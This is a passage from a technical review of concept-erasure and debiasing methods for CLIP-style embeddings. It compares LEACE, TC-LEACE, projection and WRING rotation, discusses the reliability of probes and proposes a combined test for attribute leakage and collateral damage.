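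For linear probes, LEACE caused an average loss of this kind of 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder. In the most strongly correlated group, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039. Neural networks lost at most about 0.003 even in that group. Ordinary LEACE therefore causes very little loss for a linear classifier when the attribute is only weakly related to the task. Here, the formula that slightly overestimated the damage on the X-rays explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the linear loss, using only the unedited embeddings.

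Among examples with the same task label, the erased attribute was easier to predict linearly when it was more strongly correlated with the task, as the covariance formula predicts. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label predicted the attribute with an average AUROC of 0.579 after LEACE, and 0.619 in the most strongly correlated group.

TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear loss in the most strongly correlated group. It made almost no difference in the middle group and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest, perhaps because it can delete two directions instead of one. The attack's conditional AUROC was on average 0.004 to 0.009 lower than with LEACE, but it was still about 0.9, so TC-LEACE adds little protection beyond LEACE's.

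He and colleagues had planned to test whether TC-LEACE reduces the linear loss on average across all 85 pairs. The p-values for the four encoders were between 0.014 and 0.039, each significant on its own. But the plan included twelve tests on CelebA, and running that many makes a chance success more likely. After the Holm correction, which raises p-values to account for this, the four p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, so none was significant.

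The failure is only weak evidence against the method, because the theory predicts a benefit only for correlated pairs and most of the 85 pairs are weakly correlated. The result for the most strongly correlated group fits that prediction, but He and colleagues treat it as descriptive, not as a confirmed hypothesis.

They fitted all of these erasers to labels and didn't test prompts. The conflict between the two kinds of equality would also apply to a text-defined edit, but a prompt may define either kind of direction. "A chest X-ray with a chest tube" may also point towards pneumothorax, because radiology reports often mention the two together. The difference between "a pneumothorax with a chest tube" and "a pneumothorax without a chest tube" keeps the diagnosis fixed, so it might be closer to the direction that TC-LEACE removes. Chuang and colleagues' calibration pairs also keep the class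 fixed, and they had to name the classes to work well.

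## How projection changes bias in concepts left out of the edit

In their paper on WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), Gerych and colleagues argue that projecting out one concept generally strengthens a vector's bias on other concepts, including ones nobody thought to measure. "When you do that, you inadvertently squish everything around," Gerych told MIT News in *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (2026). A user who removes gender from a search query will probably check whether the results are now balanced by gender, but few would check race, age or the background of the pictures. WRING rotates the vector instead of projecting out the concept.

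### Rescaling and overlap

Take a query vector v and two vectors d₁ and d₂ for a concept that the user isn't editing, such as two dog breeds. All three have length one. The bias of v, its similarity to d₁ minus its similarity to d₂, is then v · (d₁ − d₂). Let r be the part of v that the projection removes. The edited vector is v − r, and cosine similarity divides by its length, so

bias after = v · (d₁ − d₂) / ‖v − r‖ − r · (d₁ − d₂) / ‖v − r‖

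The first term is the original bias divided by the vector's remaining length. Since r is at right angles to v − r, that length is √(1 − ‖r‖²). If r has length 0.6, the remaining length is 0.8, and the first term is the original bias multiplied by 1/0.8 = 1.25. This factor is always above one, but it is close to one unless the projection removes a lot. If r has length 0.2, the factor is 1.02.

The other term is a shift that depends on how much the removed part overlaps with d₁ and d₂. It is zero if the two concepts are orthogonal. Otherwise it can raise or lower the bias, and it may outweigh the rescaling.

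Suppose four coordinates stand for an indoor background, an outdoor background, a labrador and a pit bull. The query is (0.6, 0, 0.64, 0.48), so it leans towards indoor pictures and slightly towards labradors, with a breed bias of 0.64 − 0.48 = 0.16. Projecting out both background coordinates and rescaling gives (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6), which removes the background bias but increases the breed bias to 0.20.

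### Rotating the vector

WRING removes r and adds a vector of the same length:

v′ = v − r + ‖r‖ w

The unit vector w lies in the removed subspace and is equally similar to every group vector. If the columns of A are the unit-length group vectors, w points along A(AᵀA)⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying this expression by Aᵀ gives 1, so w has the same dot product with every group vector.

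In the example, w is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and rotation turns the query into (0.42, 0.42, 0.64, 0.48). The query is now equally similar to both backgrounds, its length is still one, and its breed bias is still 0.16. Rotation also preserves bias in any other concept orthogonal to the removed subspace, because it changes neither the dot product of v with that concept's vectors nor the length of v.

Gerych and colleagues tested projection and rotation on synthetic five-dimensional vectors. When the concepts were orthogonal, projection amplified the bias it wasn't meant to change, while rotation didn't affect that bias. They also varied the angle between the concepts and report that projection consistently increased this bias more than rotation did.

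That isn't true of every arrangement. The next table repeats the dog example with the labrador vector tilted to a cosine similarity of 0.28 with one of the backgrounds.

| Breed bias | Before | After projection | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador orthogonal to both backgrounds | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Labrador tilted towards indoors | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Labrador tilted towards outdoors | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

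When labradors overlap with the outdoor background, rotation nearly doubles the breed bias, while projection raises it by a quarter. Rotation added an outdoor component that the original query lacked. Gerych and colleagues describe the term containing w as a dampening term, but here it causes the whole increase.

Rotation can also reverse a query's relation to the edited concept. The vector w has a positive dot product with every group vector, so a query that was unlike all the groups ends up similar to all of them.

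### Why rescaling can't reorder a search

The factor of 1.25 can't change the results of a search. Dividing the query by 0.8 raises every image's score by 25%, so the ranking and the share of labradors among the top results stay the same. The query has nevertheless become more biased by Gerych and colleagues' definition.

Rescaling does matter when an image is compared with several edited vectors, as in zero-shot classification. Suppose a photograph has no component in the removed subspace and scores 0.24 with one class prompt and 0.25 with another. If the first prompt's component in that subspace is 60% as long as the whole prompt vector, rescaling raises its score to 0.30. If the figure for the second prompt is only 20%, its score rises to about 0.255, so the prediction changes even though the photograph contained nothing the edit was meant to remove. Skipping the rescaling would avoid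 this. Rescaling can cause a similar problem in search with a fixed similarity threshold, since more images will pass it.

So if projection changes which images a search returns, the cause must be the loss of r. Each image x loses r · x from its score, and this amount varies between images. For example, if images of one racial group have larger components along the removed gender direction, those images move down the ranking.

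Removing one concept can expose a bias in another, even when the two do not overlap. Suppose a search adds 3 points to a picture's score for an indoor background and 1 point for a labrador, and a quarter of the pictures show each combination of background and breed. The top half of the ranking contains all the indoor pictures, and half of those show labradors. Without the background points, the top half consists entirely of labrador pictures. The search already added the labrador point before the edit, but the larger bonus for indoor pictures hid its effect.

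Rotation would give the same result here. For a single query, each image's score after rotation equals its unrescaled score after projection plus ‖r‖(w · x). If indoor and outdoor images are equally similar to w, this term changes every score by the same amount. Rotation can produce a different ranking from projection only if the images differ in their similarity to w.

### Searches for people and dogs

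Gerych and colleagues tested the two edits on image search, using four datasets and three versions of CLIP, one trained on a public dataset of about two billion images. For FairFace and CelebA, the queries were words about appearance, behaviour and media portrayal, such as "attractive", "bossy" and "exotic". They removed gender and measured the effect on race, or the reverse. CelebA has no race labels, so they used CLIP's zero-shot predictions instead. Spawrious has pictures of four dog breeds in four landscapes, and its queries included "guarding" and "wagging tail". The last dataset has photographs of fashion products, labelled by season, colour and gender.

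The experiments measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. This measure depends only on the ranking, so it can't detect the rescaling emphasised in the theory.

The removed directions were defined using either text or images. The text-defined directions came from prompts about a group, such as "A man with a beard is smiling", minus neutral prompts, such as "A person with a beard is smiling". The image directions were average embeddings of labelled images from each group. The table gives the average bias on the edited concept, then the average change in bias on the other concept, apparently as a percentage.

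| | ViT-L/14, edited | ViT-L/14, other | ViT-B/32, edited | ViT-B/32, other | ViT-L/14 (two billion images), edited | ViT-L/14 (two billion images), other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.167 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Projection, text | 0.150 | −0.6 | 0.161 | −0.3 | 0.162 | +0.6 |
| Rotation, text | 0.152 | −0.8 | 0.158 | +1.0 | 0.153 | +0.3 |
| Projection, images | 0.048 | +26.7 | 0.047 | +20.8 | 0.040 | +5.3 |
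| Rotation, images | 0.048 | +0.4 | 0.045 | −1.5 | 0.044 | +1.6 |

Gerych and colleagues say that text-defined directions don't debias as well as image directions, which understates the difference. Image directions removed between 65% and 73% of the bias that the edit targeted. Text-defined directions reduced it by about a tenth in one model and increased it in the other two, though the results varied so much that these changes may not be meaningful.

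Gerych and colleagues found similarly erratic results in their earlier work on BendVLM, when they searched FairFace with negative stereotypes such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". Projecting out gender prompts cut MaxSkew for gender from 0.300 to 0.155 in ViT-L/14 but raised it from 0.338 to 0.520 in ViT-B/16.

All the evidence that projection amplifies other biases in these searches comes from image directions. With text-defined directions, the average change was below 1% for projection in all three models, and rotation had no clear advantage. These edits hardly affected their targets, so they were unlikely to affect other concepts much.

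Even with image directions, the increase is uneven. The reported average rises are 26.7 ± 17.4, 20.8 ± 20.5, and 5.3 ± 16.4, so projection may not have increased the other bias at all in the model trained on two billion images.

The results for individual datasets don't help to settle the direction of the change, because the paper's appendix defines the change in bias as an absolute value:

|bias before − bias after| / bias before

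The measure of change in bias counts a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 the same as a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, and random variation between samples can only make the average larger. Rotation changed the other bias less than projection did in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, query type and edited concept on FairFace, CelebA and Spawrious. The differences were largest when race was removed on CelebA, where gender bias in queries about behaviour with ViT-L/14 changed by about 21% with projection and 0.5% with rotation. This is strong evidence that rotation disturbs search results less than projection, but some of the changes it avoided may have been improvements.

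### What rotation preserves

Most of rotation's advantage may come from keeping what the groups have in common. For two groups whose vectors have length one, w points along the sum of those vectors. Image averages have a large common part because they all come from photographs of faces (or dogs) and because of the modality gap. Projecting out two of these averages removes this common part, as projecting out two whole prompts does.

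Suppose the query has similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 with the two group averages, and the averages have a similarity of 0.95 with each other (invented but plausible figures). The query then has a component of 0.294 along their sum and 0.063 along their difference. Projection removes both components. Rotation removes the difference component and lengthens the sum component slightly, to 0.300. The difference edit has almost the same effect, except that it leaves the sum component unchanged. Projection moves the query nearly five times as far as either of the other edits, though its rescaling factor is only 1.05.

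Rotation may therefore be unnecessary, since projecting out only the difference between the image averages would have much the same effect. Gerych and colleagues did not include this edit in their comparison. Their text-defined directions are close to it, because subtracting neutral prompts removes most of the shared wording. Those directions caused little change in other concepts, but they also failed to reduce the target bias, so we can't tell from these results whether a difference edit would work with better directions.

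The overlap of image averages also casts doubt on the theory's assumption that unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are. Gerych and colleagues report average cosine similarities of at most 0.026 between the directions for different concepts on FairFace, CelebA and Spawrious, and 0.231 for the fashion images. The low figures can hardly come from plain image averages, because the average photograph of a woman and the average photograph of a Black person, for instance, share everything that CLIP's image vectors of faces have in common. If the figures come from text-defined directions, they are weak evidence about the edits that caused the amplification.

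In the BendVLM experiments, gender projection increased racial imbalance, which supports the idea that removing shared content changes search results. MaxSkew for race on FairFace was 0.606 for the unedited queries, 0.826 after the projection of whole gender prompts, and 0.594 with the image step alone. The paper's table labels these figures as KL divergence, but its column headings must be swapped, because KL divergence is an average of the quantities whose maximum is MaxSkew and can't exceed it. Rescaling can't explain the increase, since each search used a single query.

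Gerych and colleagues also replaced the projection inside a BendVLM-style method with a rotation. On FairFace, the bias on the concept left out of the edit again changed considerably less than with projection.

### Effects on accuracy

Gerych and colleagues also removed gender from a hair-colour classifier on CelebA and measured its accuracy on groups defined by gender, age, skin tone and nose shape. They also tested FairerCLIP, an earlier method that requires labels and training. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the accuracy gap in brackets.

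| | Gender (removed) | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.78% (17.02) | 87.42% (1.57) | 86.36% (5.30) | 85.88% (5.04) |
| FairerCLIP | 84.78% (11.71) | 82.66% (13.49) | 83.33% (12.75) | 84.21% (13.47) |
| Projection | 78.89% (11.87) | 85.14% (5.05) | 85.30% (6.36) | 84.55% (7.33) |
| WRING | 80.56% (9.24) | 85.59% (4.07) | 85.00% (8.88) | 85.22% (5.22) |

Projection raises worst-group accuracy for gender by 6.1 points but widens the age gap from 1.57 to 5.05. Rotation does slightly better on both, with a worst-group accuracy of 80.56% for gender and an age gap of 4.07, but its skin tone gap is wider than projection's, at 8.88 against 6.36. All three methods lower worst-group accuracy for every attribute they weren't meant to change.

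Rotation probably beats projection on gender by three photographs. The worst-performing group is usually blond men, and the standard CelebA test set contains 180 of them. If that is the group here, the unedited model's 72.78% is 131 photographs, projection's 78.89% is 142, and rotation's 80.56% is 145. The table has no error margins, so this difference may be chance, as may the differences of less than a point for age and nose shape.

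A wider gap doesn't always mean that a group is worse off. The gap appears to be the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. If it were measured from one overall average, adding it to the worst-group accuracy would give the same total for every attribute, and it doesn't. If so, rotation widened the skin-tone gap mainly by raising the best group's accuracy from 91.66% to 93.88%, while the worst group lost 1.36 points. FairerCLIP's wide gaps also come partly from gains in groups that were already doing well. Its best age group gained about 7 points, while its worst lost nearly 5.

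Gerych and colleagues measured how accurately a search of the fashion images found "Topwear" and "Bottomwear". Accuracy fell substantially in some cases, although they concluded that WRING consistently maintains it. With ViT-B/32, removing season by rotation along text-defined directions lowered accuracy for tops from 0.438 to 0.141. With the model trained on two billion images, removing colour by rotation along image directions lowered it from 0.813 to 0.632. Most other changes under rotation were smaller, and some were improvements.

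### Several shortcuts in one classifier

The idea that correcting one bias strengthens another comes from research on trained classifiers. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the second object each match the car type 95% of the time, so a classifier can use both as shortcuts.

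One method they tested was group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. They gave it labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer.

| Shortcut labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
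| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut made the classifier more vulnerable to the other. But in every case it also improved accuracy on the images that had been hardest to classify, those in which both shortcuts were misleading.

Li and colleagues trained these classifiers, so the classifiers could learn to rely more on the remaining shortcut. A projection applied to a frozen CLIP model can't cause such learning. Li and colleagues didn't test projection, but they did test unedited CLIP on ImageNet photographs. The ViT-L/14 version depended less on watermarks, texture and background than a comparable network trained on ImageNet, but adding a watermark still raised its accuracy on pictures of cartons by 12 points.

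In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) suggests that removing one shortcut can cause errors because it had been offsetting another, even if the classifier doesn't rely more on anything. Alavi calls this offset accidental support. In a simple linear model, the real evidence and each shortcut add to or subtract from the score for the correct class. Suppose the shape of the car contributes 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1.2. If only the background is misleading, the score is 1 − 1.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, and the classifier is right. Removing the object lowers the score to −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. If both shortcuts are misleading, removing the object raises the score from −1.7 to −0.5.

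In this model, removing a shortcut at most rescales the remaining weights by a common factor, which can't change any decision. Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts then never lowers worst-group accuracy, taken over every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts. In 99.4% of 19,200 simulated cases, the model correctly predicted whether a group's accuracy would rise or fall.

A two-class zero-shot classifier also adds up contributions, so projection can remove accidental support there without rescaling. But Alavi's guarantee assumes that the edit leaves the real evidence intact, so it doesn't cover cases like ALIGN on Waterbirds, where the background directions also contained information about the birds.

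## How to measure leakage and collateral damage together

Few studies test one edit for both leakage and collateral damage. The table compares the main experiments on seven kinds of edit.

| | Source of the direction | Side edited | Leakage test | Damage test | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection (Chuang and colleagues) | Prompts | Text | None | Average and worst-group accuracy | What the image vectors still contain |
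| RoboShot (Adila and colleagues) | Differences between phrases from a language model | Images | None | Average and worst-group accuracy | Whether the background is still recoverable; damage beyond the classes |
| SPD (Zhao and colleagues) | Linear classifiers fitted to labels | Images | Linear probes | Zero-shot accuracy, search recall, probes for other attributes | Nonlinear leakage |
| LEACE on faces (He and colleagues) | Labels | Images | Linear and neural network probes, overall and within each class | Retrained task probes | Match with text |
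| MANCE (Avitan and colleagues) | Gradients of a network fitted to labels | Images | New neural network | Probes for five other attributes | Leakage within a class; match with text |
| TC-LEACE on X-rays (He and colleagues) | Labels for tube and diagnosis | Images | Linear and neural network probes within each diagnosis | Retrained pneumothorax probes | Damage to other medical findings |
| WRING (Gerych and colleagues) | Prompts or averages of labelled images | Text | None | Bias on other concepts, accuracy | What the image vectors still contain |

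None of the three studies that used text-defined directions trained a probe to test whether the attribute could still be recovered. Only one of the other studies, by Zhao and colleagues, checked how well the edited images still matched text. The evidence on leakage therefore comes mostly from different edits than the evidence on damage to CLIP's zero-shot abilities.

### Whether an attribute is recoverable and whether a model uses it

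A probe can recover an attribute that a classifier doesn't use. For example, if the first coordinate of an embedding records the background and the second records the bird's shape, a probe can recover the background perfectly, but the output of a classifier with weights (0, 1) doesn't depend on it. A probe can also fail to recover an attribute that is present if the probe is of the wrong type or has too few training examples.

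When the attribute is correlated with the task, a probe for the attribute can rely on task features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the attribute's own features would give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

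Suppose the first coordinate represents the attribute and the second the task. Images with the attribute lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and images without it at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone identifies the attribute with a margin of 1. But a classifier that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, so training favours it. Projecting out its weights, as INLP would, moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, which deletes their task information. It also moves (3, −1) to (2, −2), which mixes the attribute into the task coordinate.

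Projecting out the difference between the group averages, (4, 0), would delete only the attribute coordinate. The argument therefore counts mainly against erasers that take their directions from a trained classifier. It doesn't directly apply to a direction taken from prompts, though it does apply to any probe used to check the result.

Kumar and colleagues tested the problem on text classifiers trained on examples with only one value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help predict the label. A good eraser should not change such a "clean" classifier. But when the attribute and the task were correlated in the data used for INLP, removal eventually reduced one classifier to random guessing and two others to below 60% accuracy. Stopping early didn't solve this. In an experiment with artificial text, the classifier depended more on the unwanted attribute after some rounds of removal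 than at the start.

Amnesic probing removes a property with INLP and takes a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. These results undermine that inference because a clean classifier's accuracy also falls.

INLP's lead author, Ravfogel, responded to the criticism in a comment on the forum post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, accepting that such constructions exist but calling the methods "effective in practice". The experiments on clean classifiers are evidence against that view, at least for attributes correlated with the task.

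Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply more fully in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, arguing that earlier critics tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, whereas amnesic probing tests whether the model already uses it. This distinction is important, but it doesn't invalidate the earlier results, because Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments.

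Canby and colleagues measured the completeness and selectivity of edits to BERT's embeddings. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes another property. Both range from 0 to 1. The target property was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. At its best setting in BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to push each embedding towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

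The low completeness of INLP is hard to interpret because Canby and colleagues trained their probes on unedited embeddings and did not retrain them after the edit. They point out that no real sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so an embedding with that property removed may be unlike anything in the probes' training data. Probes trained before the edit test whether an existing classifier would still respond to the attribute. Testing whether an attacker could recover it requires training a new probe on the edited embeddings.

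One can test more directly whether a zero-shot classifier uses the background by comparing its waterbird score minus its landbird score on water and land backgrounds, for birds of the same type. A difference may still have another cause, such as swimming birds having their legs hidden. Pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds would rule out such causes, and the way Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds allows this. Kumar and colleagues did the equivalent with their artificial text by changing the attribute in a sentence and measuring how much the prediction changed.

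### A combined test

The following procedure combines the strongest parts of these studies:

1. **Use separate data for the eraser, the attacker and the final test.** A logistic regression trained on the images used to fit LEACE has an AUROC of 0.5 even on new images that leak.
2. **Train several kinds of probe on both the edited and the unedited embeddings.** A logistic regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier would cover quite different rules. If a probe also fails on the unedited embeddings, its failure after the edit means nothing.
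3. **Compare each probe with the best constant guess.** For accuracy, this means always giving the most common answer. Report AUROC as well, since accuracy can hide the leakage of rare attributes.
4. **Repeat the leakage tests within each class.** Conditional AUROC does this for attributes that are correlated with the task. The separate figures for each class are also needed, because an average can hide one that leaks badly.
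5. **Measure the task with fixed prompts and with a retrained classifier.** Report average accuracy and the accuracy of every group, and count how many images the edit corrected and how many it made wrong.
6. **Test abilities that the edit should leave alone.** These include zero-shot classification on unrelated datasets, search recall, and the bias of other concepts before and after the edit.
7. **Repeat the damage tests after removing control directions instead.**

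Choices such as the number of directions belong on validation data, before anyone looks at the final test.

Waterbirds is almost too small for the first step. To fit an eraser, He et al. required at least 50 images with each value of the attribute in every class. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and setting aside a fifth of them leaves about 45. It is better to fit the eraser on the whole training set and train the attacker on the validation set. The validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so the attacker can't infer the background from the bird. But its mix of birds differs from the training set's, so averages that were equal in the training set are no longer equal, and a linear attacker may do better than chance for that reason alone.

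Fixed and retrained classifiers can yield different estimates of damage, as Holstege and colleagues found when comparing LEACE with SPLINCE. A retrained classifier shows what information is left. CLIP's users mostly rely on fixed prompts, so they also need to know whether those prompts still work.

Measuring search recall requires two sets of captions. One set is gender-neutral, like the captions of Zhao and colleagues, and tests whether the rest of a picture's content survives. The other keeps the gendered words and tests whether someone who searches for "a woman playing tennis" still gets what they asked for.

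An evaluation should report the change in bias separately for each of the other concepts, with its sign, because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth offer a related measure for the information itself. They define a concept's score as the amount by which a probe's loss is lower than that of the best constant guess, and interference as the fraction of that score lost when another concept is erased. If hair colour has a score of 0.40 before gender is erased and 0.30 afterwards, the interference is 0.25.

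Testing on a second dataset is a useful check on all of these measures, since an edit may only work on images like those used to design it. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* recommends such tests and a single score combining debiasing with the match between images and text. Combined scores make it easy to rank methods but can hide how a method fails. Canby and colleagues use the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.46 for INLP and 0.51 for PGD, a nonlinear edit. INLP leaves much of the target property in place and mostly spares the other one, while PGD removes much of the target property but damages the other one (completeness 0.73, selectivity 0.39). It is more informative to report the two figures separately, or to report leakage under a fixed limit on damage, as *MANCE* does.

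Accuracy on a small group also needs an error margin. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 80% on that group has a 95% margin of roughly 6 points either way. Comparing a classifier's predictions image by image, before and after the direction is removed, measures the change more precisely than comparing two such percentages.

### Removing random directions as a control

Deleting any direction from an embedding loses some information. To find out how much of the damage is specific to the attribute, one can remove the same number of random directions, repeat this many times, and compare the results. Elazar and colleagues included a control of this kind in their amnesic probing experiments.

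Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional vector removes, on average, k/d of its squared length. For a 512-dimensional CLIP vector, that is about 1% for five directions and 37.5% for 192. George and colleagues removed 192 identity directions and kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Removing 192 random directions might also have done little harm, since the distances between images would mostly shrink by a similar factor. Without a comparison with random directions, we can't easily tell whether the result reflects a real separation between identity and objects or just the number of dimensions left.

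A control that removes the same number of random directions may not be a fair comparison. CLIP's embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, and an attribute direction may be one of those with high variance. If it accounts for 4% of the total variance (an invented figure), while a random direction accounts for only about 0.2% on average, removing as much variance would take about 20 random directions. A fairer control would match the variance removed as well as the number of directions.

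Other controls come closer to how researchers choose the direction:

- For a text-defined edit, one can remove prompts that share the same wording but name something irrelevant.
- For a label-fitted edit, one can shuffle the attribute labels and fit the eraser again. The resulting direction reflects chance differences between groups, which tend to be largest where the embeddings vary most.

*Refining Skewed Perceptions* used random scene photographs for a similar purpose. The version of MANCE that follows the whole gradient takes its directions from a network trained to predict the attribute, so it isn't a random control.

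A random control doesn't resolve Kumar and colleagues' objection. A direction taken from a probe may remove more task information than a random direction just because the probe relied on task features. The extra damage would then not show whether the classifier used the attribute. Distinguishing these explanations would require a clean classifier, or images in which only the background has changed.

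### An edit that passes two tests and fails two others

The following example uses 1,000 invented images. Each has one coordinate for background (1 for water and 0 for land), one for shape (how much the bird looks like a waterbird), and one for texture. The zero-shot classifier adds 0.3 times the background coordinate to the shape coordinate and predicts "waterbird" if the total is above 0.5. The edit sets the background coordinate to zero.

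The waterbirds on water are swimming, so their bodies are partly hidden and their shape coordinate is only 0.4. In each row of the table, half the images have the positive texture value and half have the negative one.

| | Images | Score before | Score after | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 660 | 0 | 0 | 1 or −1 |
| Waterbird on land | 140 | 1 | 1 | 1 or −1 |
| Landbird on water, clear view | 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 or −3 |
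| Landbird on water, poor view | 50 | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.3 | 3 or −3 |
| Waterbird on water | 50 | 0.7 | 0.4 (wrong) | 3 or −3 |

After the edit, the shape coordinate averages 0.175 on both backgrounds, since 140/800 = 0.175 and (50 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.4)/200 = 0.175. The texture coordinate averages zero on both. The embedding is therefore linearly guarded, and a logistic regression for the background does no better than always predicting "land", which is right 80% of the time. A neural network that learns to square the texture coordinate can identify the background every time, because the squared value is 1 for land and 9 for water.

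| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for background, AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Nonlinear probe for background, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Linear probe for background, waterbirds only, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average accuracy, fixed classifier | 95% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy, fixed classifier | 67% | 0% |
| Average accuracy, retrained linear classifier | 100% | 100% |

The edit corrected the classification of 50 landbirds but caused the classifier to misclassify all 50 swimming waterbirds. Someone who checked only average accuracy and the overall linear probe would miss both this damage and the background information that remained. A linear probe run on waterbirds alone would have found the leak, because their shape coordinate is 1 on land and 0.4 on water.

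Before the edit, the swimming waterbirds were classified correctly only because the water raised their scores. The edit removed that boost without deleting any information about the birds. The nonlinear leak does not cause the edited classifier's mistakes, because the classifier no longer uses the background coordinate and never used texture. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 after the edit would classify every image correctly, but choosing that threshold would require labelled images or a better prompt.

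## What the results imply about spurious features being linearly separable

Researchers often describe a spurious feature, such as the background of a bird photograph, as linearly separable in an embedding. The phrase suggests that a user can subtract the feature and keep everything else. For a text-defined edit to work that well, five different claims all have to be true:

1. A linear probe can read the attribute from the embedding.
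2. One direction holds all of the attribute's linear signal.
3. No nonlinear signal remains beside that direction.
4. The direction is orthogonal to the one that separates the classes.
5. A prompt finds the direction.

Often the only evidence is a successful linear probe, which doesn't establish any of the other claims.

### A background that is easy to read and hard to remove

The invented embeddings below have four coordinates and represent images of birds on three backgrounds. All six combinations of bird and background are equally common. The last coordinate is zero for images on sand. For each of the other combinations, it is positive in half of the images and negative in the other half.

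| | Landbird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (3, 0, 0, ±2) | (4, 0, 1, ±2) |
| Forest | (0, 3, 0, ±1) | (1, 3, 1, ±1) |
| Sand | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |

Linear probes identify every background. The first coordinate is above 2 only for water, the second is above 2 only for forest, and their sum is below 2 only for sand.

Removing one direction isn't enough, because the average embeddings of the three backgrounds don't lie on a line. For example, projecting out the first coordinate leaves forest's average at 3 in the second. Projecting out both makes all three averages equal, so no linear signal remains. But the square of the last coordinate is 4 for water, 1 for forest and 0 for sand, so a nonlinear probe can still identify every background.

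The edit also shrinks the difference between the two bird averages. The average waterbird minus the average landbird is (1, 0, 1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the direction from sand to water. Removing the background coordinates deletes half of this difference's squared length.

Finally, suppose the text-defined direction for water is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), because captions that mention water often mention waterbirds too. Projecting it out of the image embeddings leaves the water and sand averages 2.4 apart, or 80% of the original distance.

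### How the five claims fare

The results most strongly support the claim that spurious features are linearly readable. In the SPD experiments, for example, a linear probe on the unedited embeddings nearly always classified gender correctly, so anyone with gender labels could recover it.

For an attribute with two values, removing one direction is always enough to remove the linear signal across a whole dataset, because linear guardedness requires only that the two groups have the same average embedding. Attributes with more values, such as race and age, can need several directions, and so can a two-valued attribute that has to be hidden within each class.

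In the face experiments of He and colleagues, neural networks still recovered the attributes easily after LEACE, which contradicts the claim that no nonlinear signal remains. Linear erasure therefore can't protect shared embeddings from someone who trains a nonlinear probe.

For ALIGN on Waterbirds, the text vectors for backgrounds and birds were indistinguishable rather than orthogonal. An edit in such a space must either remove some class information or leave some background information.

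A correlation in the data can also make orthogonal directions look parallel. Suppose a water background shifts an embedding by one unit, and a waterbird's shape shifts it by one unit in an orthogonal direction. In the Waterbirds training set, the average embedding of water images minus that of land images contains the whole background shift plus 0.84 of the bird shift, because waterbirds are much more common on water. For the same reason, the average embedding of waterbirds minus that of landbirds contains the whole bird shift plus 0.90 of the background shift. These two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.99. In the balanced validation set, the similarity would be zero, so a test for orthogonality needs balanced data.

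The claim that a prompt finds the direction has the weakest support. In Gerych and colleagues' image searches, text-defined directions reduced bias far less than directions from labelled images did, and sometimes increased it. When a text-defined edit fails, the image encoder may still represent the attribute along a single direction that the prompt missed.

### Evidence for linear structure

Embeddings have a good deal of linear structure. Zhao and colleagues, who learned interpretable axes from CLIP's image vectors, tested whether such axes could be products of noise. They rotated each image's coordinates at random, which destroys any preferred directions, and compared the results with the original coordinates. The two differed clearly for ImageNet photographs but not for images of white noise, where the p-values were 0.62 and 0.81. The preferred directions therefore depend on what the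 images show.

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. For SigLIP2, the list had 4,096 directions, but about 512 of them carried 99% of the total weight. The 512 most heavily used directions were also reproducible, with an average similarity of 0.92 across five autoencoders trained from different random starting points, compared with 0.16 for the full lists.

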